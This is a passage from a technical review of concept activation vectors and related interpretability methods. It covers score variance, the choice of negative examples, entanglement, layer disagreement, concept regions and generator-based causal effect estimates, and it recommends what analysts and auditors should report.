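Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse how a CAV's variability changes as the number of random examples, N, grows while the concept examples stay the same. They measure variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries. For logistic regression, a common linear classifier, they prove that this sum falls in proportion to 1/N, so using ten times as many random examples cuts it to a tenth. The proof assumes, among other things, that the random examples surround the average concept example in activation space and that the CAV converges to a limit. The variance of each input's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

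The score can still vary between runs, because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If an input's true sensitivity is zero, its estimate will be positive about half of the time, however small the error. If the true sensitivity is slightly above zero, the sign becomes consistent as N grows, but slowly. With a true sensitivity of 0.02 and a standard error of 1/√N, the estimate is positive 58% of the time for N = 100 and 98% of the time for N = 10,000. Averaging over many such inputs doesn't remove the noise, because their estimates all depend on the same CAV and their signs can flip together.

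Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, tables, text and image-text models. They varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value and repeated the experiment ten times. The CAVs varied less as N grew in every setting, but the variance of the scores often levelled off. They fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variances, where b is the variance that remains however large N gets. The table uses their curves for texture concepts at one layer of ResNet-50 to show how many times smaller each variance is at N = 300 than at N = 10. An exact 1/N decline would give 30.

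| Method for computing the CAV | Reduction in CAV variance | Reduction in score variance |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Difference of averages | 21 | 9.8 |

The variance of the scores fell less than that of the CAVs, as expected from the argument about signs. But with the two trained classifiers, the variance of the CAVs also fell much more slowly than 1/N, and the scores varied least where the CAVs did. Some of the levelling off in the scores therefore probably comes from CAVs that still varied between runs, rather than from inputs with sensitivities near zero. At one layer of BERT, where the CAVs were calculated as the difference of averages, the fitted variance of the score fell almost exactly as 1/N.

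How much the scores vary depends on the model. For the zebra scores with logistic regression, the curve implies a standard deviation of about 0.04 at N = 300. For the concept "female" with a support vector machine, in a model that predicts income from census data, it implies 0.27, so two runs of that test could easily give 0.4 and 0.8.

### One CAV or many

For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs, each with a modest number of random pictures. The average of s independent scores has 1/s the variance of a single score. When they split 2,000 random pictures into more batches, the average score became steadier. They recommend a single CAV with as many random pictures as possible only when the direction itself is needed, for instance to steer a model's behaviour.

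Schnoor and colleagues argue for computing one CAV from all the pictures in both cases. Smaller batches make each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is twice its standard error when the analyst uses all the pictures. By their formulas, a single CAV gives the right sign 98% of the time. Splitting the pictures into five batches multiplies the standard error by √5, so each CAV is right only 81% of the time and the input's expected contribution to the score drops from 0.98 to 0.81. The variance of that contribution rises from 0.022 to 0.030, even after averaging over the five CAVs. But if the true sensitivity is zero, splitting reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.05. Averaging therefore helps most with neutral concepts and can make the score worse for clear ones.

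Wenkmann and Garreau split the random pictures between runs but reuse every concept picture in each run, because labelled examples are scarce. Schnoor and colleagues split both sets, which would work badly for an analyst with only 30 striped pictures.

### A smooth score instead of a count

The alternative that Schnoor and colleagues propose, α-TCAV, lets an input count as a fraction:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α S(x)) over the class inputs

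Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The parameter α sets its steepness. When α is close to zero, every input counts as 0.5, and when α is very large, the formula gives the original TCAV score.

With α = 5, the four inputs count as 1.00, 0.92, 0.27 and 0.54 under the first CAV, an average of 0.68. Under the second CAV they count as 1.00, 0.76, 0.46 and 0.46, an average of 0.67. The fourth input, which changed the original score by 0.25, now changes it by only 0.02. The averages agree so closely partly by luck, because the second input's decrease and the third's increase nearly cancel.

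To choose α, Schnoor and colleagues assume that an input's estimated sensitivity follows a normal distribution around its true value, with variance σ²/N. Here N counts all the pictures used for the CAV. They derive two settings:

α† = √N / σ

α* = √N / (σ √(s − 1))

With α†, the formula divides the sensitivity by its standard error, and Φ gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive if all values were equally plausible beforehand. The example's value of 5 would be correct if the standard error were 0.2. With α*, a single CAV gives the same expected score as averaging s CAVs from separate batches, and its variance is never larger. For five batches, α* is half of α†, and the first CAV's score in the example becomes 0.66.

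A single α doesn't suit a whole class, because the noise differs between inputs. In practice the method therefore divides each sensitivity by its own standard error τ(x), which the analyst calculates from the CAV's covariance and the input's gradient:

class score = average of Φ(κ S(x) / τ(x))

Setting κ = 1 gives α†, and setting κ = 1/√(s − 1) gives α*. The variance guarantee holds when the analyst knows the covariance exactly, but may not hold when the analyst estimates it.

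The formulas give these variances for the contribution of an input whose true sensitivity is zero:

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Original score, one CAV | 0.25 |
| Original score, average of five CAVs | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV with α† | 0.083 |
| α-TCAV with α*, matched to five CAVs | 0.032 |

The setting α* reduces the variance by about a third compared with averaging. But none of these values depends on N, because both settings make the curve steeper as the number of pictures grows, which exactly offsets the better estimate of a zero sensitivity. α-TCAV therefore reduces the instability of neutral concepts, but removes it only if the analyst keeps α fixed.

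The calibrated score is best read as confidence about the sign of an effect. Like the Br score of Graziani and colleagues, it doesn't measure the effect's size, because rescaling all the gradients leaves the score unchanged. With enough pictures, even a tiny positive sensitivity counts as nearly 1 under α†.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and three trained versions of a network. They drew 250 sets of pictures at each of three sizes (40, 160 and 400) and compared α-TCAV with the average of five CAVs. The α* version had the lowest variance and closely followed the five-CAV average, while the original score from one CAV varied most. Variance fell for every method as the sets grew, so exactly neutral inputs probably didn't dominate. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so it offers little to an analyst who only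 wants to rank clearly different concepts.

The true sensitivities in such a network are unknown, so the signs from a reference CAV trained on separate pictures were used instead. α† gave the most accurate probabilities when this reference pooled all the birds, but α* was generally more robust when it gave each species equal weight. With equal weighting, the error of some smoothed scores also rose slightly as the number of pictures grew, because the CAVs used for those scores were becoming more precise estimates of a direction that partly reflected which species had the attribute.

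### What to report

A report of a TCAV result should state how many concept and non-concept pictures each run used, how many runs there were, and which pictures changed between runs. If only the non-concept pictures changed, the spread of the scores doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of concept pictures. An analyst with few concept pictures can at least leave out a different subset of them in each run and check whether the score stays similar.

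The individual scores are worth plotting, because an average of 0.5 can come from runs that all score about 0.5 or from runs that score 0 and 1 equally often. The plot should also show the scores of random sets of the same size as the concept set, computed by the same procedure. If the concept set stays fixed across runs, each random set that takes its place should stay fixed too, and there should be many of these sets. The correction for multiple tests has to cover every concept and layer the analyst tried, including those that failed. Since neither the p-value nor the smoothed score measures how strongly the logit responds, the report should also give the average sensitivity and its spread over the class.

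## Whether a concept direction means what its label says

With enough pictures and runs, an analyst can get nearly the same CAV every time, but a CAV labelled "striped" may still not point towards stripes. If the concept pictures differ from the negative set in something besides stripes, such as fabric, adding more pictures of the same kind only makes the wrong direction more stable.

### The same concept from two collections

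In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained a model that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "corn field". They took concept examples from two collections of photographs in which people had labelled the objects, ADE20k (about 20,000 photographs) and Pascal (about 10,000). For each of 32 reasonably common concepts, they trained one CAV on each collection.

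Both versions detected their concepts well. On average, the ADE20k CAVs ranked a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time, and the Pascal CAVs 88% of the time. But the two CAVs for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

This is possible because a layer with hundreds of activations has many directions that separate pictures with ceilings from pictures without them. Any of these directions can be used to detect ceilings, but they can give different results in a sensitivity test because the gradient may align with one and be perpendicular to another. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, since two CAVs from halves of the same collection would also differ. But the collections are also very different. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5%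 of the ADE20k ones.

Methods that don't use CAVs have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues also predicted the model's answers from the human concept labels. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method labels single units of the network with the concept that activates them most. Its labels differed greatly between the two datasets for 60 of 123 units, including one labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers recommend concept examples that resemble the model's training data, but acknowledge that few datasets have concept labels.

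### Concepts that are harder to recognize than the class

Explaining "bathroom" in terms of bathtubs assumes that the model can recognize bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations. They scored both concepts and classes by how well pictures with a given label ranked above those without it, adjusting for how common the label was. The median score out of 100 was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for scene classes. For a set of bird photographs, it was 2.3 for concepts and 65.9 for species.

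"Bathroom" scored 43.3 for ease of recognition. An existing method had explained it mainly by toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6), all of which are harder to recognize than the room. For each of the ten scenes examined, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to recognize than the scene itself. If a network can barely detect bathtubs, it probably identifies bathrooms by something else found in them, such as tiles.

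However, the comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on the scene labels, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of fixed activations. A low score may therefore mean that the network encodes the concept in a way a linear classifier can't detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose ease of learning as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

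The researchers also asked how many concepts people can handle. In an online study of 125 people, some participants saw a photograph, a list of concepts, and explanations that scored each of four classes by adding up the weights of the concepts present. These participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the researchers took the class with the highest score as the prediction.

| Concepts listed | Share of present concepts ticked | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
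|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

Other participants saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts. They were right 60.0% of the time and needed only 11.6 seconds per picture. Most participants (82%) preferred an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred one with 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32 mainly because of these preferences, since predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 16. The participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer might accept longer lists, but some existing methods use more than a thousand concepts.

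### One concept, several layers

A CAV belongs to one layer, and an analyst usually wants to know about the whole model. *Explaining Explainability* examines whether CAVs from two layers can have the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between the layers, a₁ the activations in the earlier one, and v₁ and v₂ the two CAVs. They are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

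Suppose that f keeps positive activations and sets negative ones to zero, as many networks do. One photograph has an activation of 2 in the earlier layer and another has −3. Adding 1 to both changes the first photograph's activation in the later layer from 2 to 3 but leaves the second's at 0, so no single vector added in the later layer can reproduce the effect on both. For smooth functions, *Explaining Explainability* proves that consistency requires f to be linear, apart from a component that repeats with period v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form.

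In a ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" from two layers matched each other better than random directions did, but not exactly. Searching for the best-fitting vector in the later layer reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

The TCAV scores can then also conflict between layers. In a network trained to classify artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Linear classifiers could still detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. In the ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" at a late layer and no clear influence earlier.

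The paper also counts how often the layers disagree about whether a concept's score is above or below that of random CAVs. At least a quarter of the layers contradicted the majority for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial pictures, and for 14% in ImageNet. The layers were evenly split for 5.5% and 2.1%. Conflicting scores can both be correct, because a step along the concept direction may add fine parallel lines at an early layer but make the picture more like a striped animal at a late one. The paper recommends computing CAVs at several layers, and an analyst should report any conflict instead of choosing the layer that looks right.

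### Concepts that occur together

A CAV for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if pictures of triangles also lie further along it than other pictures do. *Explaining Explainability* tests for this with three versions of the artificial pictures. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was.

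The researchers trained a network on each version and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle". The two CAVs had no positive cosine similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The two properties always occurred together in the third version, so nothing in training would have led the network to encode them separately.

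Entanglement also affected the scores for the class "striped triangles", whose label doesn't depend on colour. In the first network, only stripes and triangles scored high at several layers, but in the second, red did too. The paper attributes this to the entangled CAVs, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in its test pictures and so probably didn't use red. But perfect accuracy shows only that the network doesn't need red. Because red is reliable evidence of a triangle in the second version, the network may still have learned to raise the class's logit in response to it. Recolouring a triangle and rerunning the network would show whether it did.

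Concepts that exclude each other cause a related problem. Each shape has one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative similarity to one another. A step towards "red" is therefore also a step away from blue and green, and the score reflects all three.

The recommended check is to compute the cosine similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and compare them with the expected values. This can reveal entanglement only between concepts for which the analyst has trained CAVs. For example, if all the striped pictures show fabric and nobody trains a CAV for fabric, every similarity can look normal even if the CAV for stripes is entangled with fabric.

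### Concepts tied to a position

In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid laid over the picture, with a list of numbers in each cell. A CAV for that layer has the same shape, so it too can be drawn as a grid. The length of its list in each cell shows how much that part of the picture can contribute to the sensitivity:

length(i, j) = √ Σ_d v(i, j, d)²

Here i and j are the cell's row and column, and d indexes the numbers in its list. If the concept pictures always have stripes on the left, the lengths will be large on the left and close to zero on the right. The CAV then represents "stripes on the left", and gradients from the right half of a photograph hardly affect the score.

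*Explaining Explainability* deliberately produced such CAVs by restricting where the concept could appear. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often scored no higher than random CAVs. An analyst can use these CAVs to check whether a model treats a concept the same way everywhere in an image. Shifting the whole image is a broader test because it also moves the background.

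The recommended check is to plot the lengths, preferably for individual runs as well as the average, because a position bias can cancel out in the average. This plot isn't available for vision transformers, although the paper found preliminary signs of position-dependent CAVs in them.

### Why the classifier's arrow tilts

A linear classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the concept, even when the concept pictures differ from the others, on average, only in the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call these weights a filter in *Navigating Neural Space*. The classifier gives weight to any activation that helps separate the two sets of pictures, including activations that don't respond to the concept but help cancel noise.

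Suppose one activation responds to stripes and brightness, and a second responds only to brightness. Stripes raise the first by 1 on average and don't affect the second. Within each set of pictures, both activations have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because brightness varies. A good stripe detector subtracts 0.9 times the second activation from the first, which removes most of the effect of brightness. Its weights point in the direction (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from (1, 0), the direction in which stripes move the activations.

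That tilt can reverse a result. If the gradient of the "zebra" logit is (1, 2), adding stripes raises the logit at a rate of 1. Moving along the filter instead changes it at a rate of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, because the step also darkens the picture. If every input in a class had this gradient, the TCAV score would be 0 when it should be 1.

Pahde and colleagues propose to reverse the prediction. Give each picture a label t, which is +1 with the concept and −1 without it. The filter comes from predicting the label from the activations, whereas their pattern CAV comes from predicting the activations from the label. With ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, the two are

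filter CAV = (C + λI)⁻¹ c

pattern CAV = c / variance of t

Here c lists the covariance of each activation with the label, C contains the covariances of the activations with one another, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying by the inverse matrix is what tilts the filter. With two sets of pictures, the pattern CAV has the same direction as

average activations with the concept − average activations without it

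This is the difference of averages from the previous section. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show in *Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) that the ridge filter approaches this difference as λ grows. In the stripes example, a λ of 9 reduces the tilt from 42 degrees to 5. The filter also depends on the scale of each activation, while the pattern CAV needs no rescaling and has no penalty to tune.

Pahde and colleagues compared pattern CAVs with filters on pictures to which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The difference in activations between the two versions of a picture gives its true concept direction. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the pattern CAVs were closer to the true directions at all 13 convolutional layers and for all three datasets. The filters were better at separating pictures that contained the concept from those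 that didn't.

They also computed TCAV scores for artificial birds, where one body part defined each class and the others were random, so an accurate model had to use that part. In two of three networks, pattern CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while filters gave scores closer to 0.5. In the third, every method did equally well. But the comparison used only the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 would have counted as highly as a score of 1.

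Another experiment used CAVs to retrain networks to stop responding to the timestamp. For a ResNet-18, the pattern CAV raised accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 54% to 73%, while no filter raised it above 60%. But the pattern CAV also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 84% to 76%, while accuracy with the filters stayed at 82% or higher. The pattern CAV may therefore have included something the network needed for the real task.

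Averaging removes only the variation unrelated to the label. If 90% of the striped pictures and 10% of the others show fabric, the difference of averages includes 80% of the step from "no fabric" to "fabric". Suppose that one activation encodes stripes with little noise (variance 0.01) and a second is 1 for fabric and 0 otherwise. The pattern CAV is then proportional to (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees away from stripes. The unpenalized filter relies mostly on the less noisy activation and is only 5 degrees away. So neither method is always closer to the concept, and using the pattern CAV does not solve the problem of entangled examples.

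A more direct remedy is to remove the accompanying material from the examples. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to cut out the part of each picture that shows the concept, such as a beak. To build a CAV, it subtracts the average activations of segments showing other concepts from those of segments showing the target. It validates the CAV by averaging its cosine similarity with the activations of further segments that contain the concept. This average excludes segments without the concept, so a CAV that is similar to the activations of all segments could also score well.

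### When a concept is not one direction

A layer with two activations could place four kinds of animal at the corners of a square: tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (−1, 1) and cows at (1, −1). A straight line can separate any one of these classes from the rest, so a network could classify the animals perfectly. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. The striped and unstriped animals both have an average of (0, 0), so the difference between their averages has no direction. Adding stripes means moving right from a lion towards a tiger, but left from a cow towards a zebra.

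Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, use these four animals to argue that a concept should be a region instead of a vector. They measure how densely the concept examples surround a point:

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, aᵢ) over concept examples − average of κ(a, aⱼ) over non-concept examples

The function κ is larger when two sets of activations are closer together. The density is positive near the tigers and zebras and negative near the lions and cows. In practice, the researchers find the region with a support vector classifier that uses κ and can therefore draw curved boundaries. Their counterpart to the TCAV score is

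TCAR score = share of class inputs whose activations lie in the concept region

The experiments used handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs, with 200 concept examples and 200 non-concept examples each time. The method's curved boundaries detected concepts more accurately than linear ones, especially in later layers. At the last hidden layer, the correlations between TCAR scores and the true share of each class that had the concept were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for the three datasets, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. One of TCAV's errors was to associate yellow wings with American crows.

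The TCAR score uses neither a gradient nor a change in output, so it can show that a model encodes a concept but not that the model uses it. The comparison with TCAV also favours TCAR, because the benchmark is the true share of pictures with a concept, which TCAR is designed to estimate, whereas TCAV estimates the model's response.

The same caution applies to Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical example, a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer using the records of about 172,000 patients. Classifiers on its activations could identify the patients' cancer grades with 90% to 100% accuracy, and higher grades were associated with predicted deaths. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network rediscovered the grading system. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so classifiers could recover it from the activations even if the network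 did not use the grade as such.

The concept gradient of Bai and colleagues keeps the link to the output, and its direction can vary between inputs. In the square, the function g that predicts the concept could be the product of the two activations, which is 1 for the striped animals and −1 for the others. Its gradient points in opposite directions at the lions, (1, −1), and the cows, (−1, 1). However, the analyst has to train a more flexible model of the concept, which is likely to need more labelled examples. Like a linear model, it can also learn fabric instead of stripes. The result is still a slope, so saturation remains a problem.

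*Robust Semantic Interpretability* instead keeps the single CAV and takes a finite step along it. With p for the probability of the class and v for a CAV of length 1, the sensitivity is

s(x) = p(a + αv) − p(a)

The finite step accounts for curvature in the later layers, as does the large-step form of integrated conceptual sensitivity. The researchers tested the finite step on a network trained to detect cancer in tissue images, in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous ones. They changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how much the output changed. Given two images, the finite step correctly identified the one whose output changed more 92% of the time, while conceptual sensitivity did so 45% of the time, no better than guessing.

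Curvature probably explains only part of that gap. The 45% comes from the earliest of four layers. At the other three, conceptual sensitivity reached 68% to 70%, against 83% to 91% for the finite step. Even at the earliest layer, a step a hundred times smaller than usual, which is almost a derivative, ordered 81% of the pairs correctly. The way the researchers computed TCAV's sensitivity in this comparison may matter more. They used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradient, whereas a difference in probability depends on it.

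A finite step requires the analyst to choose α. The paper suggests a value that changes the probability by 0.001 to 0.1, and reports that results varied little over a wide range of values. A finite step also doesn't help when a concept has several directions. On pictures of clothes with different textures, the method ordered only 64% of pairs correctly, against 53% for TCAV, and it worked at only two layers. By the paper's measure, one direction could reproduce 24% to 44% of the activation changes caused by texture, compared with 37% to 84% of those caused by contrast.

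### Who chooses the negative set

The choice of negative set can give opposite concepts similar directions. Suppose a model has two activations, the first for whether a skin lesion has visible blood vessels and the second for whether those vessels are regular. Lesions with regular vessels average (2, 1), those with irregular vessels average (2, −1), and those without vessels average (0, 0). If the lesions without vessels are the negative set for both concepts, the direction for "regular" is (2, 1) and the direction for "irregular" is (2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both directions mostly represent the presence of vessels.

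If the gradient of the "melanoma" logit is (1, −0.5), vessels raise the logit and regularity lowers it. The sensitivity to "regular" is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 before the CAV is scaled. If nobody tests the opposite concept, this suggests that regular vessels make melanoma more likely than irregular ones do. With irregular vessels as the negative set, the CAV is (0, 2) and the sensitivity is −1.

*Explaining Explainability* found signs of this in a real melanoma classifier. With random pictures as the negative set, linear classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. But with these negatives, opposite concepts often had the most similar CAVs. For example, "regular vessels" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vessels" and of zero or less with every other concept.

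The paper concludes that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores, although the scores showed little sign of a problem. Irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect, many scores agreed across layers, and the scores looked much the same with either negative set. A plausible result therefore isn't evidence that the CAV is valid.

The other checks were useful for cues that should not affect the diagnosis. CAVs for dark borders had large lengths only along the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the linear classifiers more accurate and increased the number of significant scores, but the lengths remained uneven. For rulers, which doctors often photograph next to a lesion, the influence appeared positive at one layer and negative at another. The linear classifiers at those layers differed in accuracy by less than 1%,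 so there was no reason to trust one over the other.

The cases above were unintentional, but TCAV scores can also be manipulated deliberately. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) show that a CAV can depend strongly on the non-concept examples, and that someone can exploit this to raise or lower the scores without changing the model. Their demonstration is a worst case that works directly in activation space, so it doesn't show how easily someone could do the same with ordinary photographs.

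Letting the model's owner pick the examples is a serious problem for an audit, because the owner could try several negative sets and submit the one that makes gender look irrelevant. Every number in the report would be correct, and the score could pass a significance test, because repeated runs on the same pool of pictures share its bias. The auditor should choose the examples, or at least agree on a rule for choosing them before anyone computes a score. The auditor also needs the pictures and enough access to the model to repeat the test with negative sets from other sources. If the sign of the score changes with the negative set, the report should give each result with the comparison behind it, such as "regular rather than irregular vessels".

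## Generating images that differ in one concept

The quality of a CAV is limited by the example pictures used to compute it. An analyst who can edit the photograph itself doesn't need a CAV. They can paint out the zebra's stripes, run the network on both versions and compare the outputs. The hard part is then isolating the concept in the picture rather than in the activations, because the edit must change only the stripes.

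### What the effect depends on

The causal concept effect (CaCE) of Goyal and colleagues is the average result of such a comparison. They treat an image I as the product of a generating process g, which takes a list of concepts (objects, background, lighting) and some random noise:

I = g(C, other concepts, noise)

The effect on a classifier f is the difference between setting C to 1 and setting it to 0 while the other concepts and the noise keep their values:

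CaCE = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

The result depends on g as well as on f. An analyst could add cars by pasting the same cut-out car into every photograph or by parking real cars in the street. A classifier may respond differently to the two, so a report of an effect should describe how the analyst made the change.

Without the "do", the formula is just the difference between images that have the concept and images that lack it, which can be confounded.

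### Red bars and green bars

Goyal and colleagues compared the two quantities on artificial pictures that each contain one bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. They trained a small network on several versions of the dataset that differed in how strongly colour was related to orientation. Because a program draws the bars, they could calculate the true effect by recolouring each bar without changing its position or width. The table gives the results for the class "horizontal".

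| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

In the first row the network ignores colour, yet the plain difference is 0.21, almost entirely because of the dataset. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a perfect classifier that ignored colour would have a plain difference of 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.98, 0.96 and 0.64 for the other rows, close to the reported values. Any accurate classifier would get roughly these numbers, whether or not it used colour.

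The TCAV column has a different scale, on which 0.5 is neutral. The first row therefore shows that a colour the network ignored still pushed the logit in the same direction for about three quarters of the pictures, not that TCAV overestimated the effect by 0.76. The other three scores are all close to 1, although the true effects range from 0.39 to 0.58.

Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between colour and class, which can entangle the two directions, as with the red triangles in the previous section. But the cause could also be tiny sensitivities that mostly have the same sign, as in the similar experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, where colour was unrelated to orientation. The results for the bars include no scores for random directions, so we can't tell how unusual 0.76 is.

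The true effects also show how strong a correlation has to be before a network relies on it. In another version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and with enough training data the true effect of colour was still zero. When the proportions were 98% and 2%, the true effect was 0.47.

### Sampling pairs and editing real images

For most concepts, no program can make the change exactly, so Goyal and colleagues estimate the effect with a variational autoencoder. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and a second network, the decoder, turns such a list back into an image. In their version, both networks also receive the concept label and the class label, so z should describe whatever the labels leave out, such as the position of the bar.

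The first estimator uses only the decoder. It draws a random z, decodes it once with the concept switched on and once with it switched off, and takes the difference in the classifier's output. The estimate is the average over many draws:

decoder estimate = E[ f(D(z, C = 1, L)) − f(D(z, C = 0, L)) ]

D is the decoder and L the class label, which is the same in both images.

The second estimator starts from a real image. The encoder compresses it, the decoder rebuilds it with the concept label flipped, and the analyst compares the classifier's output for the original with its output for the rebuilt version. The analyst can do this for any chosen group of images, such as those the classifier gets wrong, whereas the first estimator covers only images that the decoder generates.

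To test the estimators on more realistic pictures, Goyal and colleagues used a dataset that other researchers use as a benchmark for explanation methods. It contains photographs of rooms with an object, such as a dog, pasted at a fixed place and size. The classifier had to tell bathrooms from showers, which they chose because the two are easy to confuse. With more distinct rooms, the classifier learned to ignore the object, so there was no effect to measure. The percentages in the table are the shares of horizontal and vertical bars that were red, or of bathrooms and showers that contained the object.

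| Dataset | True effect | Decoder pairs | Edited real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars, 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Pasted object, 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
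| Pasted object, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Estimates from the decoder pairs were within about 0.06 of the true effect. Editing real images often gave half the true effect or less, and for one set of bars it missed almost all of the effect. This may be because z still contains the original colour, so flipping the label only partly changes the picture. Editing also compares a real image with a generated one, so the estimate includes any effect of the decoder's flaws, whereas both images in a decoder pair are generated and share most of those flaws.

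The estimators were also tested on coloured handwritten digits, where each digit tended to have its own colour. Here the effect is the average absolute change in the ten class probabilities. The true effects ranged from 0.058 to 0.094. Both estimators came within 0.005 of them, while the plain difference was always about 0.06 too high. A deep classifier relied on colour more than a simple one.

These tests are easier than they look, however, because the decoder receives the confounder as an input. The colour of a bar is correlated only with its orientation, and the pasted object only with the type of room, and in each case the confounder is the class label. The experiments show that the method can separate a concept from a labelled confounder that the generator is given, but separating it from an unlabelled one is harder.

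### Blonde hair in real photographs

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", has many unlabelled confounders. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on subsets of CelebA to tell women from men, varying how many of the women and men had blonde hair. Nobody can change the hair in an existing photograph and keep everything else exactly the same, so there is no true effect to compare with. As a substitute, the researchers edited the hair with StarGAN, a separate image generator known for changing hair colour realistically.

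When 99% of the women and 1% of the men had blonde hair, the effect measured with StarGAN was 0.52. The decoder estimate was 0.59, the estimate from edited images was 0.51, and the plain difference was 0.75. When the shares were 60% and 40%, the four values were 0.05, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.15, in the same order. The estimates from edited images were within about 0.01 of StarGAN's in every selection.

That agreement is weaker evidence than the bars provide, because Goyal and colleagues calculated the StarGAN values in the same way, by comparing each real photograph with its edited version. If both generators had learned to soften the jaw slightly whenever they lighten the hair, the two sets of values would agree but both would be wrong.

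### A known effect and a dummy concept

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for cases where there is no true effect to compare with. The first uses the class label as the concept. Changing the generator's label from 3 to 7 should greatly change a digit classifier's output, and if it doesn't, the generator probably hasn't learned what each class looks like. On the coloured digits, the effect was 0.152. The maximum is 0.2, because a complete switch from one digit to another changes only two of the ten probabilities, each by 1.

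For the second check, the analyst gives each image a dummy label by tossing a coin and trains the generator with this label as a concept. The label is unrelated to the image, so its effect should be zero. The measured effect was 0.003.

Failing either check suggests that the estimates are substantially wrong, but Goyal and colleagues stress that passing both doesn't guarantee they are right. A generator could handle the coin toss perfectly, because it is unrelated to everything else in the picture, and still fail to separate blonde hair from the make-up, age and gender that are correlated with it.

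### Searching for the concept with a generator

*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents *StylEx*, a system that finds concepts before people name them, which reverses the usual order. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. This type of generator has thousands of internal settings, many of which each control one visible property, such as pupil size. Training also penalizes the generator if the classifier's output for a rebuilt image differs from its output for the original, so the generator has to reproduce the details that the classifier responds to.

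The search for concepts is an exposure test on every setting:

1. Move one setting up or down in many images that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class.
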